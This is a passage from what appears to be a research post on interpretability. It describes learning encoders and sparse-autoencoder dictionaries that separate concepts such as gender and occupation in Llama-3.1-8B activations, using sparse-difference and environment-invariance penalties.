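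A small encoder maps the activations to as many coordinates as there are concepts. One part of the loss requires these coordinates to predict the class. Another requires some examples from two different classes to differ in only one coordinate. For the accountants, changing gender is enough to move between the "male" and "female" classes, so gender gets its own coordinate.

If the log probabilities of the classes are linear in the concepts, the first part alone recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture and a constant. The second part then separates the concepts if, for each one, there is a pair of classes between which only that concept has to change.

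Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies with simulated behaviour based on gender and three levels of occupational income. They scored how far each coordinate captured only one concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a baseline trained to reconstruct the input and predict the behaviour scored 0.05. Their method, which replaces reconstruction with the sparse-difference term, scored 0.86. The separation probably comes mostly from the sparsity of changes between classes, even though behaviour labels were also available.

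Ready-made SAEs did less well. The two latents that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49 in any layer, and using labels to choose the best latent for each concept raised this to 0.76. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because there is little reason for an SAE to have a single latent for "high-income occupations", a category the researchers constructed from employment statistics.

The method is designed to find mediating concepts, so it keeps gender if the model uses gender. But in this test the researchers generated the behaviour from the labels, not from Llama's own computation. In a second test, they used Llama's actual refusals of harmful prompts and found one coordinate that seemed to represent harmfulness and another that seemed to represent topic. This interpretation is tentative because there were no known concepts to compare the coordinates with. The researchers leave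 steering with the coordinates to future work.

### Comparing environments

None of the objectives above checks whether a feature's relation to a label stays the same in different settings, which is the test that invariant risk minimisation applies. Extending that test to a dictionary would mean adding its penalty on any gain from rescaling the predictor, for example

γ Σₑ (∂Rₑ(s·w·z)/∂s at s = 1)²,

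where z is the code, w the weights of a predictor that uses it, and Rₑ the prediction error in environment e.

If the dictionary already separates gender from nursing, the predictor can satisfy this penalty by not using the gender latent, without any change to the dictionary, so applying the penalty to the predictor alone is simpler. The penalty could improve the dictionary if gender and nursing share a latent, because a predictor that relies on that latent also relies on the unstable correlation. The loss would still have to give enough weight to reconstruction error, or the dictionary could drop gender altogether and stop describing the network's activations.

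A penalty could also work without labels by counting how many latents change in frequency between environments. Suppose that two collections of biographies each contain equal numbers of nurses and professors, and that half of the professors are women. If 90% of the nurses are women in the first collection and 60% in the second, a "female" latent would be active in 70% of the first collection's texts and 55% of the second's, while a "nurse" latent would stay at 50%. With combined latents, "female nurse" would fall from 45% to 30% and "male nurse" would rise from 5% to 20%. The penalty would favour separate latents because only one of them changes in frequency, compared with two of the combined latents. It would not reveal which feature is spurious, because the "nurse" latent would change in frequency in the same way if one collection contained a higher proportion of nurses.
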